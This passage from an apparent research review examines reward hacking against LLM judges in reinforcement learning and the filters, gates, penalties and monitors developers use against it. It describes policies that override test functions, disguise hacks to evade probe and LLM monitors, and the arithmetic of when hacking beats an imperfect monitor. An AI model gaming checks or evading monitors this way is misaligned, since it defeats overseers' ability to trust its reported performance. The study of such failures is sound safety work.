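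A stronger judge also reduced exploitation but did not eliminate it. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, policies trained with a weak judge gained about seven times as many undeserved credits as those trained with a strong one. On medical questions, overall quality fell by 2.26 points with the weak judge and 0.95 with the strong one. Both judges made much the same kinds of error, such as accepting an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion. The policy trained with the strong judge gained less from these errors and did not find new types to exploit. Each setting had only one training run, but the result is a useful counterexample to the idea that exploitation always shifts to new types of error.

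### Displacement or net gain

If filters only displaced errors, they would not improve answers. The runs by Lyu and colleagues come close to this, since a delay of 10 or 20 steps is small in a run of 300. Dynalize's benchmark gains suggest that filters can do more. The kind of exploit may explain part of the difference. Lyu's policy switched from one kind of non-answer to another, and both are useless to someone who wants a problem solved. In counselling, most exploits were bad habits in replies that were still partly useful, so a reply with two of them is better than one with four.

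A filter can also make matters worse by hiding the behaviour it was meant to limit. *CoRe* (2026) describes a model that rewrites search queries for a video service, with a learned relevance model as the judge. Each rewrite was cut to a fixed number of tokens before scoring. Text beyond this cap could not lower the score, so rewrites ran on until the cap stopped them. Below the cap, the rewriting model added clauses naming several things the user might have meant, because the judge slightly favoured matching keywords. The developers added one penalty for length below the cap and another for hitting it, which was necessary only because the cap had hidden the excess text from the judge.

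Gates like the one on code that doesn't compile seem to hold up best. In *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience* (2026), an agent could save plain text with a Word document's file extension and still earn partial credit from a rubric judge that read only the text. Training collapsed after step 40 without a check on the file, but the reward kept rising steadily when a gate gave zero to missing or invalid files. The gate removed the credit for files that don't open, but the rising reward isn't an independent check of quality, and the policy may have found other ways to raise its score.

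Rules that recognise an exploit by its appearance are more likely to stop working during training. In *hacktrace* (2026), a penalty based on the words in a program lost its effect as training went on, while a different penalty kept working. *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (2026) reports a similar decline for detectors that read a model's internal representations. When the researchers added the detectors' output directly to the training loss, the strongest detector kept hacking low for roughly 300 steps. By step 720, none of the detectors used this way flagged the test examples of hacking at its original threshold, even in runs where hacking was still rare. Using detectors to adjust the reward instead kept hacking near zero in all three runs. How long a filter works therefore depends on how developers apply it as well as on what it detects.

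The evidence suggests that filters can bring a net gain, but it doesn't support leaving a list of rules unchanged through a long training run. After blocking an exploit, developers need to measure quality again and look for new exploits, including faults opposite to the one they blocked. Regularly updating the list is the natural remedy, and Dynalize is the best evidence for it so far. To test this directly, researchers could train one policy with an evolving list and another with a fixed list of the same size, then compare both with a policy whose training was simply stopped early.

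## What a filter shows about the judge and its designers' trust, and what it hides

Developers who keep blocking exploits end up with a list of rules, which outsiders often see without any measurements of the judge. If a team penalises long answers, for example, outsiders may infer that its judge overrates them and that the team knew this. Both conclusions can be right, but they need different evidence.

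### From a rule to its designers' beliefs

The reasoning runs as follows:

1. Designers add a rule where they expect the judge to err.
2. This rule corrects one particular error, such as giving long answers too high a score.
3. So the designers expected their judge to make that error.

The first premise is ambiguous. If it means that designers add rules *only* where they expect the judge to err, the conclusion follows, but the premise is false because DAPO has a length penalty and no learned judge. If it means that designers add a rule *whenever* they expect an error, the conclusion doesn't follow, because they may also add rules for other reasons.

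A weaker version of the argument survives, in which the rule raises the probability of distrust without proving it. By Bayes' rule,

odds of distrust after seeing the rule = odds before × P(rule | distrust) / P(rule | no distrust).

A rule that takes much extra computation and has only one obvious purpose is much better evidence of distrust than one that everybody uses. Suppose, with invented figures, that the odds are even that a team distrusts its judge's handling of length. If 80% of teams with that distrust would set a length cap, but so would 60% of other teams, to save memory, then seeing a cap moves the odds only to 1.33 to 1, a probability of 57%. Suppose the odds are also even that a team worries about order effects. If half of the worried teams would judge every pair in both orders, but only 2% of the rest would, since it doubles the number of judgments and has few other uses, then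 seeing a team do this moves the odds to 25 to 1, or 96%.

The second premise can also fail, because a rule's effect may differ from its purpose. The copy penalty that Pham and colleagues tested mostly taught a model to refuse questions, which would be hard to guess from the penalty's design.

A filter is also evidence of only limited distrust. A team that expects the judge to make one kind of error may still rely on it for everything else, and would have no reason to correct the scores if it thought the judge was worthless.

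### Other reasons for the same rule

Apart from distrust of the judge, the most common reason for a filter is cost. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, trained a model to write short biographies and checked its claims against Wikipedia pages cut to roughly their first 2,000 tokens. They give cost as the reason for the cut, though an outsider might guess that long pages confuse the judge, and they report that it made fact-checking only slightly worse. If anything, the limit adds errors, since a true claim can look unsupported when the evidence for it is further down the page.

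*Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) has a similar rule for training a judge that can call external tools. On questions about safety and general helpfulness, the judge earns its formatting reward only if it uses no tools. The stated aims are to accommodate tasks that don't require reasoning and to discourage unnecessary tool calls.

Teams also copy recipes that have worked elsewhere. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, a 2015 Google paper by Sculley, Holt and colleagues, describes how engineers test a group of model inputs together, find that the group helps, and under deadline pressure add all of them, including some that do nothing. A team can likewise adopt a training recipe with all six of its filters, and may never have seen the error that one of them was written to correct.

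A rule can also express a company's taste. Meta's team disliked emojis and exclamation points in its data, and OpenAI wanted fewer mentions of goblins. A judge may correctly predict that users enjoy such things, in which case the company is overriding its users' preferences rather than correcting the judge's mistakes.

Human labels can also be the problem. Developers usually test a judge against a "gold" label, made by combining several human ratings of each item. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) point out that items that are ambiguous, or on which raters disagree on principle, may have no single correct label. When a rule drops close pairs of this kind, it removes questions without one right answer rather than mistakes by the judge. The same problem affects any count of the judge's errors, since some of the "errors" will be reasonable answers that the gold label left out.

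Finally, designers may expect trouble from the policy no matter what does the scoring. Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention* covers AlphaEvolve, a system that repeatedly rewrites a program to raise its score. It recommends rejecting programs that use certain functions, running each program twice on the same input, and suspecting any that finishes within microseconds, because it has probably hard-coded the answer. These checks protect an evaluation function written in code, so they reflect an expectation that a strong search will find flaws in almost any scorer, rather than distrust of a learned judge.

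### Evidence that separates the explanations

A stated reason is the most direct evidence of what designers believed, especially when they also report the observation behind it. Kenton and colleagues limited the length of their critic's messages after seeing it win almost every debate with longer ones. A reason like "to prevent reward hacking" is weaker evidence, because a team can write that about any rule, including one it copied. A team can also have more than one reason, as DeepSeek did when it cited both reward hacking and the resources that retraining would take.

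Training with and without the rule provides evidence about the judge. If removing the rule raises the judge's score but lowers the score on an independent check, the judge was rewarding something harmful that the rule had held back. Dynalize's results fit this pattern. An improvement from adding a rule is weaker evidence that the judge was flawed, since DAPO's length penalty raised a competition score by three points in training that used no learned judge. Even a clear result doesn't show what the designers expected when they wrote the rule.

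A threshold tuned against a judge's measured errors is evidence about both the judge and its designers' trust in it. *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, from AICET, a centre at the National University of Singapore, describes a test of 14 language models as checkers of feedback. The models recognised valid feedback more than 96% of the time but caught invalid feedback less than 25% of the time. Majority voting reduced the worst-case error only from 17.6% to 14.8%. Rejecting feedback whenever at least four of the 14 models objected reduced it to 2.8%.

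Some arithmetic shows why such a low threshold works. Suppose each model catches 25% of invalid items, wrongly flags 4% of valid ones, and errs independently of the others. At least eight of the 14 will then flag an invalid item about 1% of the time, while at least four will do so 48% of the time. At least four will wrongly flag a valid item only about 0.2% of the time. Real models don't err independently, so Podkopaev (2026), in *When LLM judges agree, should we believe them?*, recommends giving less weight to judges whose outputs are highly correlated. Still, a threshold of four out of 14 makes sense as a response to judges that are too agreeable, and it is hard to explain by cost, convention or taste.

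### Why a missing filter doesn't show trust

If a report mentions no filter for an error, one may well exist anyway, because companies rarely publish a full account of how they train their models. The team may also have missed the error, or found no rule that could catch it. Word lists, for example, are bad at catching flattery.

Some designers correct the judge itself, so there is no filter to see. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes judges that accept an agent's fluent claim to have completed a task it failed. The researchers keep the judge model unchanged and repeatedly revise its rubric, using a small set of attempts with known outcomes. They clearly distrust the original judge, yet they add no rule after it. Google's *Set up a basic judge model (part 1)*, on Chrome for Developers, similarly advises revising the prompt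 until the judge's verdicts consistently match people's, then testing it on new inputs.

Direct evidence that designers trust a judge is more useful than the absence of a filter. *ParaAgent* (2026) compares a judge that supplies part of the training reward with human labels on 100 reference examples. The judge agreed with people on 89% of verdicts about quality, 83% about faithfulness to the sources and 81% about usefulness. The paper concludes that the judge provides a reliable reward, so the researchers evidently trust it. But the reference examples are unlikely to contain the tricks that a policy might learn during training, so high agreement on them doesn't show that the judge can resist those tricks.

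### How far each rule defers to the judge

Filters differ in how much influence they leave to the judge's score. The score has a lot of influence when a filter removes duplicates by ranking answers by score, because it determines which near-copy stays.

Margin rules discard some of the judge's verdicts but never reverse one. They use the judge's own confidence to decide which to discard, which assumes that this confidence tracks accuracy. *Investigating the Role of Reasoning-Language Alignment in Monolingual Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) notes that validations of judges, including its own, report agreement with people but not calibration. In one of its examples, the system was asked which kind of dragon nests by a fictional sea. It gave the correct name and quoted the source, but the judge gave the answer the minimum score of 1, while a human reviewer gave it 4. A margin rule could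 have kept a verdict that favored a bad answer over this one by a large margin.

Penalties leave the judge's score less influence than that, gates leave it even less, and replacing the judge with a program leaves it none.

A rule's size can change its place on this scale. If scores run from 0 to 1, a penalty of 1 is as final as a gate. How often a rule applies also matters, because a gate that affects one answer in 1,000 may change less overall than a small penalty on half of them. More deference to a judge does not always mean more trust in it. Meta's team knew that its two judges often disagreed, and still kept any example that either one rated highly.

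The table lists filters roughly from most to least deferential.

| Filter | Failure it answers | Stated reason | Rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3: remove near-duplicates, ranked by score | Repetition that a judge can't detect one answer at a time | None given | Common practice, or saving compute |
| LLM-jp-4: drop pairs with lengths more than 1.5 times apart | Judge prefers one length | To counter length bias | The rubric itself asks for detail |
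| Constitutional AI: clamp probabilities to 40–60% | Overconfident verdicts | Policy became more extreme without it | Some answers have no clear winner |
| Intuit: penalty on long reasoning | Output stops being valid JSON | Seen in early runs | Judge likes long reasoning (unlikely, since it scores the recommendation) |
| Debate: word limits with a penalty | Judge is swayed by long critiques | Critic won almost every prompt | Shorter debates need less compute |
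| Ant Group: zero for flattery and self-praise | Judge rewards praise | Found in answers with suspiciously high rewards | Product taste |
| Lyngkhoi and colleagues: limit of 0.2 for no shared vocabulary | Judge rewards fluent invention | To limit unsupported answers | General precaution in a library used with many judges |
| DeepSeek-R1: programs grade mathematics | Policy exploits the reward model | Reward hacking and retraining cost | Exact checking is cheap and available |

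The stated reason makes clear in only some of these rows whether the filter corrects the judge or serves its designers' taste. Ant Group's rule, for example, could easily do both.

### When a rule makes the error visible

A rule can help people find out how the judge goes wrong if the team keeps the right records, starting with the reason for the rule. Without that reason, nobody can tell later whether the problem has gone away.

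The second is a count of how often each filter was triggered. *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026), a test of agents that summarise medical evidence, reports that 11 of 780 attempts reached a cap of 40 messages. In eight attempts, a program found that the answer cited a source the agent had never retrieved. Readers can therefore see that these two rules had little effect on the scores. Every verdict from the LLM judge was readable, whereas in AICET's test about 9.7% of the judges' outputs were malformed or missing.

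Counts of how often a filter fires are most useful alongside the judge's original scores. Suppose a rule flags 400 of 10,000 answers, a hit rate of 4%, and a reviewer reads 100 of the flagged answers and finds 80 bad. If the judge had accepted 60 of those 80, its false-positive rate for this pattern is 75%, and the rule is covering a serious flaw. If the judge had accepted only four, the rate is 5% and the rule is nearly redundant, though its hit rate is the same. When a filter runs before the judge, the team lacks these scores unless it also sends the judge a sample of blocked answers.

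*When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Russell, 2026) shows how much there is to learn from checking the messages that judges flag. MagicSchool, which makes AI products for teachers and pupils, uses LLM judges to flag unsafe or unhelpful messages. Only 0.6% of the flags were correct. The team then required repeated runs of a judge to all agree before raising a flag, chose a judge model separately for each task and softened the rubrics. Precision rose to 49%, and confirmed false alarms fell by 99%.

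A rule that requires unanimity can achieve this by missing real failures, so Russell's team also kept a set of deliberately awful examples. All 21 of the team's deployed judges still caught every one. But the examples were synthetic and extreme, so the judges may now miss subtler failures.

Designers also need to keep rejected items. Lyngkhoi and colleagues acknowledge that when an agent explores several courses of action and abandons some, AgentTune's log contains only the accepted path. The discarded attempts would make useful negative examples for preference training, but they can't be recovered from the log. If a learned score chose the path, nobody can later check that choice.

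The last step is to test the judge without the rule against an independent check, and even a crude check can be enough. In *When the Judge Gets Played* (2026), a small model trained on one set of factual questions showed little change for about 400 steps, then jumped to about 95% correct on a different set, according to an LLM judge. None of the other models in the experiment did this. The researchers searched the model's responses for the correct answer or its main words and found that the model wasn't correct.

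This check resembles AgentTune's vocabulary gate, which a policy could learn to pass by quoting a few words. Here, matching words did not increase the policy's reward, so training did not encourage it to add them just to pass the check. A simple rule may therefore be more useful when it is not part of the reward.

### When a rule hides the error

Silent deletion is the simplest way to hide a judge's error. If a team drops every answer with the minimum score and keeps no copy, the correct answer about the dragon disappears. The remaining data looks clean, and nobody learns that the judge rejects correct answers that include an extra framing sentence.

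Substituted scores can do the same. *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (2026) describes a training method in which an LLM judge scores an agent's stated beliefs at every turn. When a call to the judge fails, that turn receives the batch's average score. This keeps training running, but failures can't change the reported average. If 10% of calls fail and the others average 0.6, the reported average is 0.6, even if every answer behind a failed call deserved zero and the true average was 0.54. A policy could even gain by producing text that makes the call fail whenever the judge would have scored it below average. Reporting the number of failed calls would make this easy to notice.

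Other rules limit the damage from a judge's error without correcting its cause. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) tested this with a judge that lists a response's faults and a model that then revises the response once. On an instruction-following test, responses met 84% of the requirements before revision. When the judge hadn't seen the instructions, revision lowered this to 70%. A rule that limited revision to the judge's top complaint, or its top three, did not remove the harm. Showing the judge the instructions raised the figure to 88%.

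The judge contributed little to that improvement, because revising without any report produced 87%. On mathematics problems, however, revising without a report cut accuracy from 88% to 69%, while a report from an informed judge kept it at 86% and one from a blind judge kept it at 85%. The judge's access to information therefore made a large difference on the instruction test but almost none in mathematics.

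Suppressing a symptom after training hides even more. OpenAI's instruction not to mention goblins made the model mention them less often in users' conversations but didn't remove the underlying habit. A team that monitored only those conversations could have concluded that the reward was fine.

### Correction cascades

Rules that hide an error also make it harder to fix. Sculley and colleagues describe this problem in what they call a *correction cascade*. Engineers have a model for one problem and need to solve a slightly different one, so they train a second model that applies a small correction to the first one's output. Then someone builds a third on top of the second. Each layer depends on the errors of the layer below, so improving one model can make the whole system worse, which Sculley and colleagues call an improvement deadlock.

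Their corrections were learned, while filters are mostly written by hand and so are easier to read, but the dependence is the same. Suppose a judge scores every answer 0.1 too high. The team wants answers worth at least 0.7, so it sets the cutoff at 0.8. If it then switches to an accurate judge and keeps the same cutoff, only answers worth at least 0.8 pass. On hard prompts, where even good answers might be worth only 0.75, nothing passes, and those prompts drop out of the data. Benchmark results fall, much as they did when Meta's strict coding rule removed hard prompts. The team may blame the better judge and go back to the old one.

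The number of affected systems can also grow without anyone noticing. Sculley and colleagues use the term *undeclared consumers* for systems that rely on a model's output without the model's owners knowing. Suppose another team trains a reward model on the filtered data. That reward model learns from what the old judge and its filters let through, so fixing the judge later won't fix the reward model. The team may not know that the filters exist.

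Sculley and colleagues recommend building the correction into the original model, or accepting the extra work of a separate model for the new problem. For a learned judge, the first option means retraining the judge or rewriting its rubric. They also suggest keeping a fixed version of a signal until engineers have fully vetted an update, though this means using an older version for longer.

They advise regularly removing one input at a time and measuring the result, to find inputs that no longer help. Developers can test filters the same way, but when two rules cover the same fault, removing either one changes nothing because the other still works. Both rules then look useless, although deleting both would bring the fault back. Several of Dynalize's penalties overlapped in this way. A team should therefore delete one rule, then repeat the tests before deleting another.

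Leftover rules can do damage even when forgotten. Sculley and colleagues illustrate the general risk of obsolete code with the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost $465 million in 45 minutes, apparently because old experimental code behaved unexpectedly.

### When a detector becomes part of the reward

A team with a good detector for an exploit can use it to monitor training or make it part of the reward. Wong and colleagues studied the second option in November 2026. Their main experiment trained a 4-billion-parameter policy on programming problems ten times for each method, with the data in a different order each time. Code that ran earned 0.5 points, and passing the tests earned another 3. The prompt named the function that would run the tests, and a policy could write its own version of that function. That version replaced the real one and passed everything.

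The researchers tried two kinds of detector, a probe (a small classifier that reads the policy's internal activations) and an LLM judge. They used validation data to set each detector's threshold so that it would flag about 5% of honest answers. A flagged answer lost 3 points.

Most runs still ended in hacking. With the judge as monitor, the final model solved 12.7% of the test problems, barely more than before training. Yet simulated monitors with lower or similar accuracy did as well or better when their mistakes were random. The researchers' reward figures show why a 90% accurate monitor should be enough if its mistakes stay random. The expected rewards are

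hacking: 3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8

honest attempt: 0.35 × 3 + 0.5 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25,

where 35% is roughly how often honest attempts succeeded when hacking began. Honesty pays better. But if the policy learns to disguise its hacks and the monitor catches only half of them, hacking earns 3.5 − 1.5 = 2. With the same rate of false alarms, hacking becomes the better choice once the monitor catches fewer than 75% of hacks. Random mistakes don't offer a policy any pattern to learn, while a real monitor's mistakes do.

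The policies found such patterns. Against the LLM judge, the share of hacks followed by a block of explanation rose from 5% to 29%, and the share that printed labelled test cases rose from 5% to 21%. Each feature was only weakly related to the judge's mistakes, so no single feature explains the evasion. Against the probe, policies first used hacks the probe already missed, and later changed their internal activations so that it missed more.

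Once a monitor is part of the reward, the number of answers it flags is no longer a reliable measure of hacking. If 40% of answers are hacks and the monitor catches 90% of them, it flags 36% of answers. If hacking later doubles to 80% but the monitor catches only 15% of it, it flags 12%. A team that tracked only the flags would think it had solved most of the problem.

A second judge may not reveal this. In three of the runs, the training judge's accuracy fell by 43%, while three other judges that played no part in the training lost between 30% and 34% on the same outputs. Wong and colleagues suggest that stronger judges or better prompts might avoid this, but an independent check is safer if it doesn't rely on a language model.

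When penalties were light or infrequent, policies kept hacking without needing to evade the monitor. With a very heavy penalty proportional to the monitor's score, 40% of runs broke down and produced only wrong answers. Removing flagged answers from training, instead of penalising them, kept policies from changing their activations to avoid the probe, but they still learned hacks that the probe had missed from the start. Removal brought no benefit when the monitor was an LLM judge.

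The four judges tested had similar accuracy on a fixed test before training, but the more capable ones were more reliable during training. With GLM 5.1 as monitor, the final model solved 19.4% of problems. Because accuracy before training was a poor guide to which judge would work, designers can take less reassurance from tests like ParaAgent's, which also compared a judge with human labels on fixed examples.

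The researchers then applied these lessons to two other tasks, lowering the thresholds so that monitors flagged more answers, mixing in easier problems, and using a stronger judge. In a medical chat task, the reward gave half credit for agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis, to imitate a flattery-prone judge. The improved LLM monitor cut such agreement by 23.2 percentage points without lowering accuracy. In the biography task, where the policy could earn more by inventing details, the monitor cut this behavior by 86.2 points, while the best probe cut it by only 9. That probe had caught 68% of the inventions in its training data but only about 30% of those that appeared during reinforcement learning.

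Training on a detector can work, but Wong and colleagues conclude that no method fully removed hacking without affecting performance. They used one small policy and loopholes they understood in advance. A team facing an unknown exploit has no ground truth for checking whether the monitor is working, which is a good reason to keep at least one detector out of the reward.

### Auditing the judge directly

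Filters would matter less as evidence if developers measured their judges and published the results. In October 2026 Google published guidance on measuring judges that evaluate AI outputs. The guidance states that LLM judges "are not objective arbiters of truth," according to *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026), but it still recommends using them. A company can therefore openly distrust judges in general while continuing to rely on them.

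The first part is to score the same output several times and measure how much the scores vary. Large swings suggest that the rubric is too vague. Small swings don't show that the judge is right, because a judge that always adds points for length can still score consistently. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, 2026) makes this distinction in its title.

The second part is to compare the judge with human experts, using a measure that corrects for chance. Cohen's kappa is a common one:

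κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

The correction matters because most items in a test are often good. If 950 of 1,000 items are good, a judge like those in AICET's test, which accepts 96% of good items and catches 25% of bad ones, agrees with the experts 92% of the time. But it accepts about 95% of all items, so chance alone would produce about 90% agreement, and kappa is only 0.21. Chrome for Developers' *Build an expert judge* recommends a kappa of at least 0.61 when comparing labellers. The best configuration Soumik tested would fall short of that standard, with a kappa of 0.549 and 71.0% agreement with the reference labels.

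The third part is to use more than one judge. Separate judges can each score a single quality, such as accuracy or tone, which reduces the risk that neat formatting will raise the score for accuracy. Google also recommends running at least two different models on the same output, because growing disagreement can reveal that a judge has deteriorated. This helps when only one of the models changes. It would have helped less in the experiment by Wong and colleagues, where tricks learned against one judge also fooled the others.

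Tools exist for parts of this work. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) presents one for testing how reliable an LLM judge is. *Skewed Score*, from the UK AI Security Institute, describes a statistical model that estimates a judge's biases while researchers use its scores.

For someone deciding whether a filter is still necessary, the most useful figure is usually the judge's false-positive rate on the kind of output the filter blocks. Measuring this with random samples is inefficient. To estimate a catch rate of around 25% to within 10 percentage points, a team needs about 72 bad outputs, and if only 5% of outputs are bad, experts have to read about 1,440 to find that many. Collecting bad examples on purpose, as Russell did, takes much less work, and the answers a filter has rejected are a ready supply if the team has kept them.
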